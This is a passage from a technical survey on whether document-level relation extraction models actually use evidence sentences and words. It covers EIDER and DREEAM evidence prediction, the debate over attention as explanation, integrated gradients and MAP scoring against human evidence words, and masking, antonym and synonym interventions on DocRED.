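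That result dates from 2023 and is little guide to what current models could score. Later work has kept the basic design. *Anaphor Assisted Document-Level Relation Extraction* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reused DREEAM's evidence loss in a model that also tracks pronouns. *GEGA* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added graph layers that process the attention before the system sums it by sentence. *GLiDRE* (2025) reports that leading supervised systems still generally extend ATLOP, and that DocRED and Re-DocRED are the only widely used English benchmarks with evidence marks.

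Evidence scores are not standard in newer evaluations, however. *KnowRA* (2025), for example, reports four versions of relation F1 but no evidence F1. Evidence F1 would be hard to interpret on one of its two datasets, Re-DocRED, because many relations there have no marked evidence.

### Choosing the right sentence without using it

E2GRE's structure gives little support to Huang and colleagues' claim that evidence prediction makes the system's relation extraction interpretable. Deleting the evidence classifier after training would leave every relation score unchanged, and the same is true of EIDER's first pass over a document. The evidence classifier can therefore identify the right sentences even if the relation classifier relies on the entity names.

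The shared encoder links relation classification and evidence classification. When Xie and colleagues trained EIDER's evidence classifier without the relation classifier, its evidence F1 on related pairs fell from 80.3 to 51.1, which they attribute to the shared encoder getting too little training. Vectors that help identify relations evidently help identify evidence too, but this does not show that a particular relation score depends on the sentences cited for it.

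A simple comparison also shows that the task requires little reading. Xie and colleagues wrote name-tracking rules like those in the previous section, but theirs also follow pronouns and phrases such as "the album". The rules scored 77.4 on related pairs, only 2.9 points below the trained classifier.

EIDER can select the right evidence and still output the wrong relation. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases where its relation output differed from DocRED's label. In 18 of them, they judged that EIDER was right and the label was wrong. They attributed only one to wrong evidence, compared with 21 to failures of reasoning, such as not working out what a pronoun refers to. In one case, the text says that the cellist Ronald Leonard won a competition "while a student at the Curtis Institute of Music". EIDER selected that sentence as evidence but output no relation between him and the institute.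 This mistake is visible because the relation is missing. If EIDER had output "educated at" based on the names alone, the evidence would have looked just as good, and evidence F1 would have counted it as a success.

### The dispute over attention

DREEAM's evidence weights are more likely than EIDER's evidence classifier to reflect what the model uses, because they help determine the relation score. If the weights in the example moved from "capital" to "singers", the context vector would change, and the score for "country" would probably change too. EIDER's evidence classifier has no such effect on the first pass.

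It is less clear how much the attention weights matter, because the context vector is only one of the classifier's inputs. ATLOP and DREEAM combine it with a vector for each entity, which also contains information from the entity's name and the surrounding text. When Zhou and colleagues trained ATLOP without the context vector, relation F1 fell only from 61.1 to 60.1. A model can therefore do almost as well without the vector, but a model trained with it may rely on it more than the small drop suggests, since the one trained without it may have learned to compensate.

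DREEAM's own results support the same conclusion. Evidence training raised its evidence F1 from 42.8 to 52.1, which means the attention moved considerably, but relation F1 rose only from 61.0 to 61.4. The classifier apparently reached similar decisions even though the attention was distributed differently.

The meaning of a weight on a token is also uncertain, because by the last layers of an encoder, each token's vector contains information from other tokens, possibly in other sentences. Ma and colleagues show two documents in which a model without evidence training tended to put its attention on the full stop of each sentence. People would not cite a full stop as evidence, but its vector may summarise the sentence before it. After evidence training, the model put more weight on the marked sentences and on informative words, such as "received" for the relation "award received". Zhou and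 colleagues had earlier published a more favourable example, in which the original ATLOP gave high weights to "born" and "died" for John Stanistreet and Bendigo. These are a few chosen examples from slightly different models, so they do not establish how often either pattern occurs.

Researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent text classifiers and found that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the reason for the prediction.

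Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model's actual weights can be informative even if other weights are possible. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, while a model must learn one way of producing weights for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether explanations must be faithful or only plausible.

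The reply helps only partly for DREEAM. The 42.8 is interesting because that model was trained only on relations, and nobody had trained its attention to match people's choice of evidence. With the additional articles, and still no evidence training, the figure was 47.1, the same as E2GRE's. Some of this agreement could come from attention to sentences that contain the names, which are usually the ones that annotators marked. The 52.1 is higher but is weaker evidence about the model's reasons, because a training loss directly rewarded the match.

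### EIDER's second pass

EIDER also has a way to make its predicted evidence affect the final decision. After the first pass, it joins the evidence sentences for an entity pair into a short text, in their original order, and runs the relation model again on that text alone. Let $S_{\text{doc}}$ be the margin by which a relation's score exceeds the threshold class on the full document, and $S_{\text{evi}}$ the same margin on the short text. EIDER outputs the relation if

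$$S_{\text{doc}} + S_{\text{evi}} > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a single number chosen on the development set. Relation F1 was 61.5 from the full document, 60.4 from the evidence alone and 62.5 from the sum.

The short text can help by bringing distant statements together. In an article about the orangutan King Louie, sentence 1 places him in the film *The Jungle Book*, and sentence 3 says that he tried to learn the secret of fire from Mowgli. The model identified Mowgli as a character in the film from these two sentences alone, but not from the full document. The combined score was high enough for EIDER to output the relation.

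The second pass applies something close to the sufficiency test described earlier to every candidate relation, and a high $S_{\text{evi}}$ means that the cited sentences are sufficient. This improves on a classifier whose output does not affect the predicted relation. On average, the predicted evidence also seems to contain most of the information needed to predict relations, since relation F1 is only about a point lower without the rest of the document.

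But EIDER doesn't require $S_{\text{evi}}$ to be high. An article on the entrepreneur Oleg Tinkov names him as the founder of Tinkoff Bank in sentence 5 and gives the year of its founding, 2007, in sentence 6. EIDER selected only sentence 5 as evidence, although that sentence doesn't contain the year. It found no founding date on the second pass, but its score on the full document was high enough that it still output the correct year.

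A stricter system could reject any relation that the model cannot recover from the evidence alone, but Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that it would miss many correct relations. Their system, SAIS, uses a second pass only for the relations about which the model is least certain. When they relied on the evidence-only scores for those relations, precision rose from 66.6% to 73.2%, but recall fell from 58.7% to 45.6%, a loss of more than a fifth of the correct relations the system had found before.

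Even a strict version would not rule out reliance on names, because the short text usually still contains both names. The improvement in relation F1 doesn't show that the model has learned to use evidence either, because an ordinary ATLOP model with no evidence training improved about as much as the full system. When Xie and colleagues selected sentences for that model with their rules and added the second pass, its relation F1 rose from 61.0 to 62.1. A later section covers tests of whether EIDER is more robust to changes in the text.

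The second pass tests sufficiency but not comprehensiveness, so it doesn't show what the model relied on in the first pass, when it had the whole document. A variant by Lu and colleagues weakens the connection between the passes further by running the second on a different model, trained without the evidence loss. They argue that a model trained to concentrate on evidence loses information if it filters a text that consists only of evidence. A high score on the second pass then shows that the cited sentences are enough for the second model, but the first might not have reached the same relation from them.

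## Comparing attributed words with human words

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a model's prediction. Unlike the systems in the previous section, they do not use annotators' marks. Chen and colleagues used one such method, integrated gradients, to rank the words of DocRED articles for each prediction, then compared the rankings with the evidence words in DocRED-HWE. The two rarely matched. The models may have relied on the wrong words, but the attribution method and the scoring formula can also produce a mismatch.

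### How integrated gradients works

The gradient of a model's output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. It fails as a measure of importance where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, which would make $x$ seem unimportant, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

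Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the real input $x$ and accumulates the gradients along the way. For a model with output $F$, the score of the $i$-th input number is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

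where $\alpha$ is 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. A language model represents each token by hundreds of numbers, so a token's score is the sum of its numbers' scores. Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value.

Suppose a toy model represents each word by one number, 1.5 for "Sweden" and 0.5 for "capital". Its output for the relation "country" is their sum, capped at 1. The sum is 2, so the output is 1, and both gradients are 0 because a small change to either word leaves the sum above the cap. With a reference of zeros, the output starts at 0. The sum then rises steadily from 0 to 2 on the path to the input and reaches the cap halfway. Each word therefore has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. Multiplying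 each word's number by this average gives scores of $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ for "Sweden" and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for "capital".

The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the model's output on the input and on the reference. This property, called completeness, always holds for integrated gradients. But a word's score need not equal the effect of deleting the word. Without "capital", the toy model's sum is 1.5 and its output is still 1, yet "capital" gets a score of 0.25.

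Integrated gradients can also give no credit to a word that the model needs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, here 1 and 3. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives all the credit to the 1. A method that adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results gives each number half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Similarly, when a relation follows only from two statements together, like the one between Riddarhuset and Sweden, integrated gradients might give one statement all the credit even if the model needs both.

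Attribution can reveal a shortcut that nobody was looking for. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method, integrated gradients, to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a number, but "charles" scored highly as a sign of a yes-or-no question. They could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a flaw in the model from a flaw in the attribution method, so they defended integrated gradients by proving that it has desirable mathematical properties. Chen and colleagues cite this work for the method's "verified simplicity and faithfulness", but the work does not verify faithfulness by experiment.

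### Names and full stops

Chen and colleagues applied integrated gradients to ATLOP and to DocuNet, which arranges a document's entity pairs in a grid and processes it like an image. They collected and counted the five highest-scoring words for predictions on DocRED's validation set. Entity names and punctuation, especially full stops, were common. The special markers that the encoder adds around a text also appeared, but Chen and colleagues considered them harmless because every input contains them and nobody can change them.

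They blame the way language models learn from text. Function words and punctuation are so frequent, they argue, that a model learns to associate them with almost any word, including the words that express relations. They make a similar argument about names that often occur in articles with a particular relation. They support both arguments with a causal diagram, but they did not vary the training text to test either one.

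A count of top-ranked tokens also favours tokens that are common in the documents. Nearly every sentence has a full stop and few contain "born" or "capital", so even a random selection would include many full stops. The count needs to be compared with how often each token occurs.

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) studied a small model that judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Punctuation made up about 10% of the four highest-ranked tokens with integrated gradients, but not with methods such as LIME (described below). They attributed this preference to the method rather than the model, because almost every example has two sentences ending in full stops, so the full stops cannot indicate the answer. But two full stops already make up about 8% of an average 24-token example, so integrated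 gradients may have picked punctuation about as often as chance would, rather than favouring it.

A model can also depend on a full stop without using it as evidence for the relation, because the full stop's vector in the last layers may summarise the preceding sentence. Integrated gradients scores the input vectors, which precede any such summary, but blanking a full stop in the input could still remove the place where the model builds the summary. A high score for the full stop would then be correct, even though the information came from the words before it.

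The finding about names is better supported than the finding about punctuation, because experiments that remove or replace the names also show strong reliance on them. A later section covers these experiments.

### Position effects

Chen and colleagues also averaged token scores by position in the document. Some positions had much higher averages than others, although human evidence was spread almost evenly. They suggested that models had learned to associate certain positions with relations, or that training had distorted the vectors that encode position. These averages are least reliable between positions 450 and 500, because few documents are that long.

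Averaging scores by position mixes the effect of the position with the effect of the words there. Wikipedia articles usually open with the name of their subject, so a model that relies on names equally at every position would still have high scores at the first few. Separating the two effects requires moving the same text to different positions.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) ran two such experiments in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. In the first, they trained BERT and a newer encoder, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so the highest-scoring token should have been equally likely to occur at any position. They measured how far its positions departed from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the departure was between 0.11 and 0.23 with integrated gradients and between 0.39 and 0.53 with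 plain gradients. A curve with peaks can therefore appear even if position does not predict the label in the training data.

In the second experiment, the models had to detect statements about causes in real text. Each example contained three sentences, which appeared in all six possible orders. Both models had an F1 above 98. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence, so reordering the sentences did not entirely remove the position effect.

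Some position effects come from the model itself. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) estimated each position's influence in ten language models both from gradients and by blanking one token at a time and measuring the change in output. The average distance between the two profiles was only 0.06. Two simpler estimates, which do not adapt to how each model combines information between layers, were more than 0.6 from the blanking results. These models read text from left to right, unlike the encoders in most relation extraction systems, but the result shows that gradients can measure a real effect of position.

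The peaks in Chen and colleagues' curve could therefore come from the words at those positions, the attribution method, or the way the encoder handles position in general. None of these would mean the model had learned to link a position with a relation.

### Scoring the match with human words

To summarise how well a model's ranking matches the human evidence words, Chen and colleagues used mean average precision (MAP), a measure common in the evaluation of search engines and recommender systems. They take the $K$ highest-ranked words for a relation and compute its average precision:

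$$\text{AP}(K) = \frac{p_1 h_1 + p_2 h_2 + \dots + p_K h_K}{K}$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if the word at rank $i$ is a human evidence word for the relation and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the share of human evidence words among the first $i$ words. The formula adds up the precision $p_i$ at each rank that holds a human evidence word and divides the sum by $K$. $\text{MAP}(K)$ is the mean of this score over all relations.

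Suppose people marked four words for a relation, and the model's top ten include two of them, at ranks 3 and 8. Precision is 1/3 at rank 3 and 2/8 at rank 8. These add up to 0.583, and dividing by 10 gives a score of 0.058. A perfect ranking would put the four human words at ranks 1 to 4, with a precision of 1 at each, and would score $4/10 = 0.40$.

The perfect ranking scores only 0.40 because the formula divides by $K$. The usual form of average precision divides by the number of relevant items, which is four here, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and the model's ranking scores 0.146.

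Chen and colleagues computed MAP for five models: ATLOP with BERT, ATLOP with RoBERTa (a later encoder of the same type), DocuNet, SSAN and KD. SSAN builds the links between entity mentions into its attention, and KD was trained partly on automatically labelled documents. The comparison excludes EIDER because its second pass makes gradient-based attribution impractical. All five models scored below 10%. Chen and colleagues compared these scores with the much higher ones of ordinary recommender systems and concluded that the models do not understand documents as people do.

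### Why a MAP below 10% can be a good score

DocRED-HWE has about 3.8 human evidence words per relation. If $K$ is larger than the number of human words for every relation, a perfect ranking scores the average number of human words divided by $K$. Above about $K = 38$, even a perfect ranking scores below 10%.

A random ranking provides the opposite comparison. Tang and colleagues report an average of 203 words per DocRED document. If every relation had 3.8 evidence words in a document of that length, the two extremes would be roughly:

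| K | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 38% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 0.1% |

The perfect scores would be somewhat higher if the dataset's total counts a word only once when it supports several relations. Even so, a score below 10% at $K = 100$ is no basis for judging a model, because no ranking could do much better. At $K = 10$, the ranking in the worked example scored 5.8%, although it placed half of the human words in its top ten. A score of 5.8% is about ten times what a random ranking would get.

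Chen and colleagues did not report a random baseline. Their comparison with recommender systems does not replace one, because the highest possible score depends on how many relevant items each user or relation has. They also suggest summarising each curve by the area under it, which would include many values of $K$ at which good and bad rankings score almost the same.

The curves are more informative at small $K$. MAP(1) is the share of relations for which the top-ranked word is a human evidence word. A score below 10% means that people had not marked the top-ranked word for more than nine relations in ten. The ceiling cannot explain a score this low, because a perfect model could reach 100% on MAP(1).

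Part of the explanation could be that people seem not to have marked the names of the entity pair. A model that ranked the two names first and the four human words next would score 0 at $K = 1$. At $K = 10$ its precisions would be 1/3, 2/4, 3/5 and 4/6, which gives a score of 0.21 instead of the 0.40 it would get by ranking the human words first. Rescoring a model's ranking without the names would show whether it ranks the human words just below the names or hardly uses those words.

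The curves also allow comparisons between models, because the ceiling at any given $K$ is the same for all of them. ATLOP with BERT scored highest, followed by ATLOP with RoBERTa and by DocuNet, with KD and SSAN roughly level at the bottom. The order by relation F1 is very different. On DocRED's validation set, ATLOP with BERT had the lowest F1 of the five, at 61.1, and KD had the highest, at 67.1. A higher F1 evidently did not require closer agreement with people about which words matter.

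Chen and colleagues found a similar order when they masked the human evidence words and counted how many predictions changed (see the next section), so the MAP order is less likely to be an accident of the attribution method. But the comparison covers only five models, and the lead of ATLOP with BERT is harder to interpret than the differences among the other four, which all use RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa split words differently and have different word vectors, so the attribution method may not work equally well for both.

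Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) avoided the ceiling problem in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* by selecting as many of a model's top-ranked words as people had marked in the same text, then measuring agreement by kappa. In the worked example, one of the model's top four words is among the four that people marked. In a 200-word document, this gives a kappa of 0.23, while a perfect ranking would score 1. They report a kappa of 0.46 for a RoBERTa model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Film reviews are much shorter than DocRED articles, and the task is simpler, so this figure is only a rough guide to what a relation model might reach.

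### The choice of reference

Changing the reference can change which word ranks first, even when the model and the text stay the same. A second toy model outputs twice the number for "capital" plus the number for "Sweden", with no upper limit. The numbers are 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. With a reference of zeros, "capital" scores $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ and "Sweden" scores 0.5. With a reference of 0.2 for each word, "capital" scores $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ and "Sweden" scores 0.3, so "Sweden" ranks first.

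Chen and colleagues used vectors of zeros, as Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended for text. The argument for zeros is that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents no importance. However, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input, unlike the black image they used as a reference for pictures.

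Later researchers often preferred to use the mask token as the reference, since it replaces hidden words when encoders such as BERT are trained. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that a zero vector could happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning, while the mask token is trained to stand in for any word. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) had already found no clear pattern in integrated gradients scores for a question-answering model, and suggested that the zero reference might be the cause.

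A good reference should also produce an output near zero, because the scores divide up the difference between the model's output on the actual text and its output on the reference. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output on texts made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. For texts of 25 to 100 tokens, the output was between 0.05 and 0.08 for mask tokens and between 0.69 and 1.12 for padding. For a text of one token, the outputs were almost the same, at 1.36 for the mask token and 1.40 for padding. DocRED articles are long, so these results favour the mask token, although they may not carry over to relation models.

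Researchers also have to decide whether to blank the special markers. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four references for RoBERTa and kept the special markers unchanged in all of them, so they always scored zero. Chen and colleagues describe a reference made entirely of zeros, under which markers can receive nonzero scores. This may be why markers appeared among the top words. ATLOP takes its entity vectors from the asterisks it places before names, so blanking them would disrupt the model in a way that has little to do with the text.

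Researchers can choose the reference and several other settings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested integrated gradients with all eight combinations of a zero or mask reference, 100 or 1,000 steps, and gradients taken from either the model's probability or the raw score behind it. A low MAP from one version does not rule out a better match from another.

### From word pieces to words

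Encoders split unfamiliar words into pieces, and each piece gets its own score, while people mark whole words. Researchers therefore have to combine the scores, and how they do so affects names in particular. Suppose "Riddarhuset" has four pieces that score 0.1 each, while "capital" is one piece that scores 0.2. If the researcher adds up the scores, "Riddarhuset" gets 0.4 and ranks above "capital". If the researcher takes the highest score instead, "Riddarhuset" gets 0.1 and ranks below "capital".

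Eberle and colleagues gave each word the maximum score among its pieces, while *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summed the scores. DocRED contains many foreign names that an English encoder splits into several pieces, so summing would tend to move names up the ranking. Summing also lets positive and negative scores cancel out.

Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, used a BERT model to predict whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing. The human evidence was professional editors' corrections, such as the replacement of a misspelled word. They scored each token by multiplying its gradient by its input vector, then ranked words by score. The ranking matched the editors' corrections better when they ignored the sign of the scores, and attention weights matched better still.

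A misspelling is why such a sentence needs editing, so a model that detects these sentences well probably uses the misspelling. The poor match with gradient scores may therefore come partly from the gradient method. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model could also have learned other signs of careless writing.

### Four attribution methods on the same relation model

Tang and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether the method matters in relation extraction. They trained a RoBERTa model on a version of DocRED in which each example asks for the relation between one pair of entities, and compared four attribution methods:

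- The input gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each token at the actual input.
- Integrated gradients used mask tokens as the reference and 30 steps.
- DeepLIFT compares the model's internal values on the input with those on a reference, and passes the difference back through the network layer by layer.
- LIME removes random parts of the text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

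For each method, they ranked the sentences by the average absolute score of their tokens and kept just enough of the top ones to reproduce the prediction, as described earlier. The model was the same throughout, but the evidence F1 was not:

| Method | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|
| LIME | 54.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 67.3 |
| Input gradient | 68.3 |

The model appeared to agree with people much less when measured with LIME than with the input gradient. The simple rule of selecting every sentence that names at least one of the two entities scored 61.5, slightly above integrated gradients. After Tang and colleagues trained the model further, using evidence marks for a tenth of the examples, all four methods scored between 70.3 and 73.5, so the choice of method mattered less.

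Plain gradients and DeepLIFT both agreed with people better than integrated gradients did, which conflicts with the theoretical case for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues had criticised plain gradients for missing inputs whose effect has levelled off, and DeepLIFT because it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Better agreement with people does not prove that a method describes the model more accurately, since an accurate method should agree poorly with people when the model relies on the wrong sentences. But the results show that a gap of several points between a model and people can depend on the choice of method.

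Chen and colleagues ranked words rather than sentences and used a different reference, so Tang and colleagues' figures are not an estimate of how much Chen and colleagues' MAP scores would change with a different method. Averaging over a sentence hides many differences between individual words, so the method could well affect word rankings more than sentence rankings.

### How far attribution methods agree

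Attribution methods often disagree with each other. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Position* (2026), a paper on models of DNA, found low agreement among five methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME, for each of the three models it tested.

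Kamp and colleagues (2024) compared how well methods agree with each other and how well each agrees with a shuffled copy of its own scores. Their measure runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Integrated gradients scored 0.58 or 0.59 with the other methods, but 0.60 with its own shuffled scores. A version that multiplies the result by the input, as the formula used by Chen and colleagues does, did slightly better, scoring 0.58 to 0.64 with the other methods and 0.58 with its shuffled scores. Both results depend on a rule for selecting important tokens that Kamp and colleagues then improved. Under the improved rule, every method agreed more with the other methods than with its own shuffled scores.

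Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The survey lists the choices behind them, such as how to define a word's absence and which reference to use. Two methods can both be correct and still differ if one compares the text with a blank input and the other measures the effect of a tiny change to the text.

Kamp and colleagues suggested that a method that disagrees with most others is probably less faithful, just as an experimental result is more credible if different techniques reproduce it. The 2025 study of position effects offers some support, since the methods that differed most from the others also tended to have the strongest biases. However, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several methods, including integrated gradients, with the effects of directly changing features inside a model,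 and found that agreement among the methods did not correspond to those effects. That experiment tested internal features rather than words, but it is a reason not to treat agreement among methods as proof that they are faithful.

Rankings can also change when the model changes slightly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the features are correlated, as words in a text usually are. It added random noise to ten copies of a small encoder and ranked words by the attention they received. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% swapped order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. "Extremely" and "poor" swapped half the time. The 88% fell to 14.5% for copies that differed through ordinary fine-tuning, so the noise exaggerates the problem. Still, the text a relation model reads has several names and phrases that point to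 the same answer, and retraining the model could change which of them ranks first.

### Testing attributed words against random words

A more direct test is whether the highest-ranked words affect the prediction more than other words do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires this as part of its definition of faithfulness, under which the scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input. It argues that gradient methods fail this requirement because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while people make larger ones, such as replacing a word.

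*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept the 20% of tokens that the attribution method ranked highest, removed or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. It then did the same with random selections of equal size. If the attribution method has found important words, its selection should usually preserve more of the prediction than the random ones.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using attention weights and gradients to attribute predictions to words. When they kept only the attributed words, these did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In a positive film review, "a" and "movie" could outrank "gorgeous". Chen and colleagues'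 lists of top words contain similar oddities, and in Basu and Chakraborty's experiments such oddities often came from poor attribution.

The outcome also depended on whether the unselected tokens were deleted or replaced. For one model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, selections based on attention beat random selections 86.4% of the time when the unselected tokens were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time when they were replaced with words from other texts.

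Integrated gradients needed too much memory for the largest of these models, but Basu and Chakraborty tested it on BERT, which is closer to the models used in relation extraction. On short film reviews, the words that integrated gradients selected preserved 49% of the prediction signal, second to LIME's 62%. On long reviews, they preserved only 15%, compared with 52% for plain gradients. DocRED articles are closer in length to the long reviews.

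The selections from integrated gradients were not significantly better than random on any of the five datasets, but this is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. Each text was compared with only 100 random selections. After correction for testing about 500 texts at once, a result could count as significant only if at least 50 or so texts beat all of their random selections. A score of zero therefore means that fewer than about a tenth of the texts did so.

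Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether attributions that match human evidence are more faithful. For three language models and about 400 examples each, they compared the overlap between attributed words and human words with how often the attributed words beat random ones. The correlation was below 0.04 in size for every model, so on that task, a match with the words people marked gave almost no indication of whether the attributed words mattered to the model. The sample was large enough to detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more, so they could not rule out a weak relationship.

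## Removing or changing the evidence

An attribution score estimates how much a word matters. A more direct test, called an intervention, is to change the word and run the model again. If two versions of a text differ only in one phrase, any difference between the model's outputs comes from that edit. An intervention doesn't require a reference vector or a rule for combining word pieces.

When an edit changes the prediction, the cause may be the oddness of the edited text and not its meaning. An unchanged prediction shows that the original words were not necessary, but the model may still have used them. For example, the capped toy model in the previous section gave the same output without "capital" because "Sweden" alone reached the cap, but removing "capital" would have changed the output if "Sweden" had already been removed.

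### Masks, antonyms and synonyms

Chen and colleagues used the evidence words in DocRED-HWE to carry out three interventions on six relation extraction models. In their example, World War II, "which starting at [sic]" 1 September 1939, interrupted a man's training. The relation between the war and the date is "start time", and the evidence words are "starting at".

| Test | Replacement for "starting at" | Correct answer | Model's answer |
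|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | two mask tokens | no relation | no relation |
| Antonym | "ending at" | no relation | start time |
| Synonym | "beginning at" | start time | start time |

The published example lists "no relation" as the correct answer for the synonym too, but this must be a mistake, since "beginning at" means the same as "starting at". The model therefore fails only the antonym test.

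Masking hides all the evidence words for a relation. The antonym and synonym tests change only the first one with a suitable replacement in WordNet, a database of English words that lists synonyms and antonyms. If the antonym test reaches a form of "be" first, it adds "not" after the verb. Chen and colleagues restricted the substitutions to relations with a single line of reasoning, because a second statement elsewhere in the document could keep the relation true. This left 2,002 relations for the antonym test and 5,321 for the synonym test.

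The table gives the percentage of the relations a model had originally predicted that it still predicted after each edit.

| Model | Masking | Antonym | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP (BERT) | 79.4 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| ATLOP (RoBERTa) | 83.0 | 90.4 | 96.0 |
| DocuNet | 83.2 | 91.5 | 97.2 |
| EIDER | 85.4 | 92.8 | 97.9 |
| SSAN | 85.5 | 91.2 | 98.3 |
| KD | 88.7 | 95.5 | 98.7 |

A model that depended on the evidence words would score near 0 in the first two columns and near 100 in the third. All six models scored high in all three. When masking changed a prediction, the new answer was almost always "no relation", and fewer than 1% of predictions switched to a different relation.

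On its own, the stability in the synonym column could mean either that a model recognizes "beginning at" as a synonym of "starting at" or that it ignores the phrase. The other two columns suggest that the model usually ignores it, and Chen and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

EIDER is trained to pick out evidence sentences, but it kept slightly more of its predictions after masking than ATLOP did with the same encoder, RoBERTa. That training did not make EIDER more sensitive to the words in those sentences.

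### Whether the edits change the right answer

The masking test is the best supported, because annotators had already checked that they could not infer the relation from the masked text. Chen and colleagues do not report a similar human check for the antonyms and synonyms.

Replacing a word in the evidence with its antonym does not always change the relation. If the evidence for who performed an album is "first album by", replacing "first" with "last" changes the claim about the album but not the performer, so a model would be right to keep its prediction.

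WordNet also lists synonyms for every sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, cite a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". For "recommend", WordNet offers "urge" as well as "commend". They examined 26,600 substitutions made by a program that uses WordNet to fool text classifiers, and found that 20.2% of the new words matched the sense of the original, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense. The program looks for substitutions that change the classifier's answer, which probably favours bad synonyms, so the proportion of bad synonyms in DocRED-HWE may be lower. If many of those synonyms were wrong too, the models' stability is even less of a strength, because their predictions stayed the same when the text had stopped making sense.

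Faulty antonyms could explain part of the antonym result but not most of it. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) swapped words in questions about a text for others of the same grammatical type, and looked for cases where a model kept its answer. They read 100 of these cases and found that 51% were valid, meaning that the new question made sense and the old answer was wrong. In the rest, the new question was ungrammatical or incoherent, or the old answer was still correct. For swapped names, 84% were valid.

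If only 51% of the antonym edits in DocRED-HWE were valid, a model that responded correctly to every edit would have kept 49% of its predictions. The six models kept at least 90%. Faulty edits could account for that only if at least 90% of the edits had left the relation intact.

### Text that models do not normally see

Another objection is that relation models are not trained on documents containing mask tokens, so their behavior on masked text may be weak evidence of how they behave on ordinary text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for testing explanations on edited texts that resemble the training data.

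Masked text is more unusual for some models than for others. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, masked words in sentences from film reviews and counted a result as abnormal if it was more surprising to the model than 99% of the original sentences. For a small language model trained to follow instructions, between 93% and 99% of the masked sentences were abnormal. For a version of the same model fine-tuned on the reviews, at most 0.5% were. The relation models are also fine-tuned, and their encoders were pretrained on general text with mask tokens, so they are probably closer to the fine-tuned version.

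Strange text should also make predictions less stable, so it could account for some of the 11% to 21% of predictions that changed under masking. If so, the models depended on the evidence even less than the table suggests. Strange text does not readily explain why the other predictions stayed the same.

However, an encoder trained to guess masked words might well reconstruct words like "starting at" from "World War II", two masks and a date in 1939. The model's prediction would then depend on the names and its earlier training. The annotators had to disregard what they knew about the war, but the model did not. The next section discusses whether a model is wrong to keep a relation that is true in the world.

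### What an unchanged answer can hide

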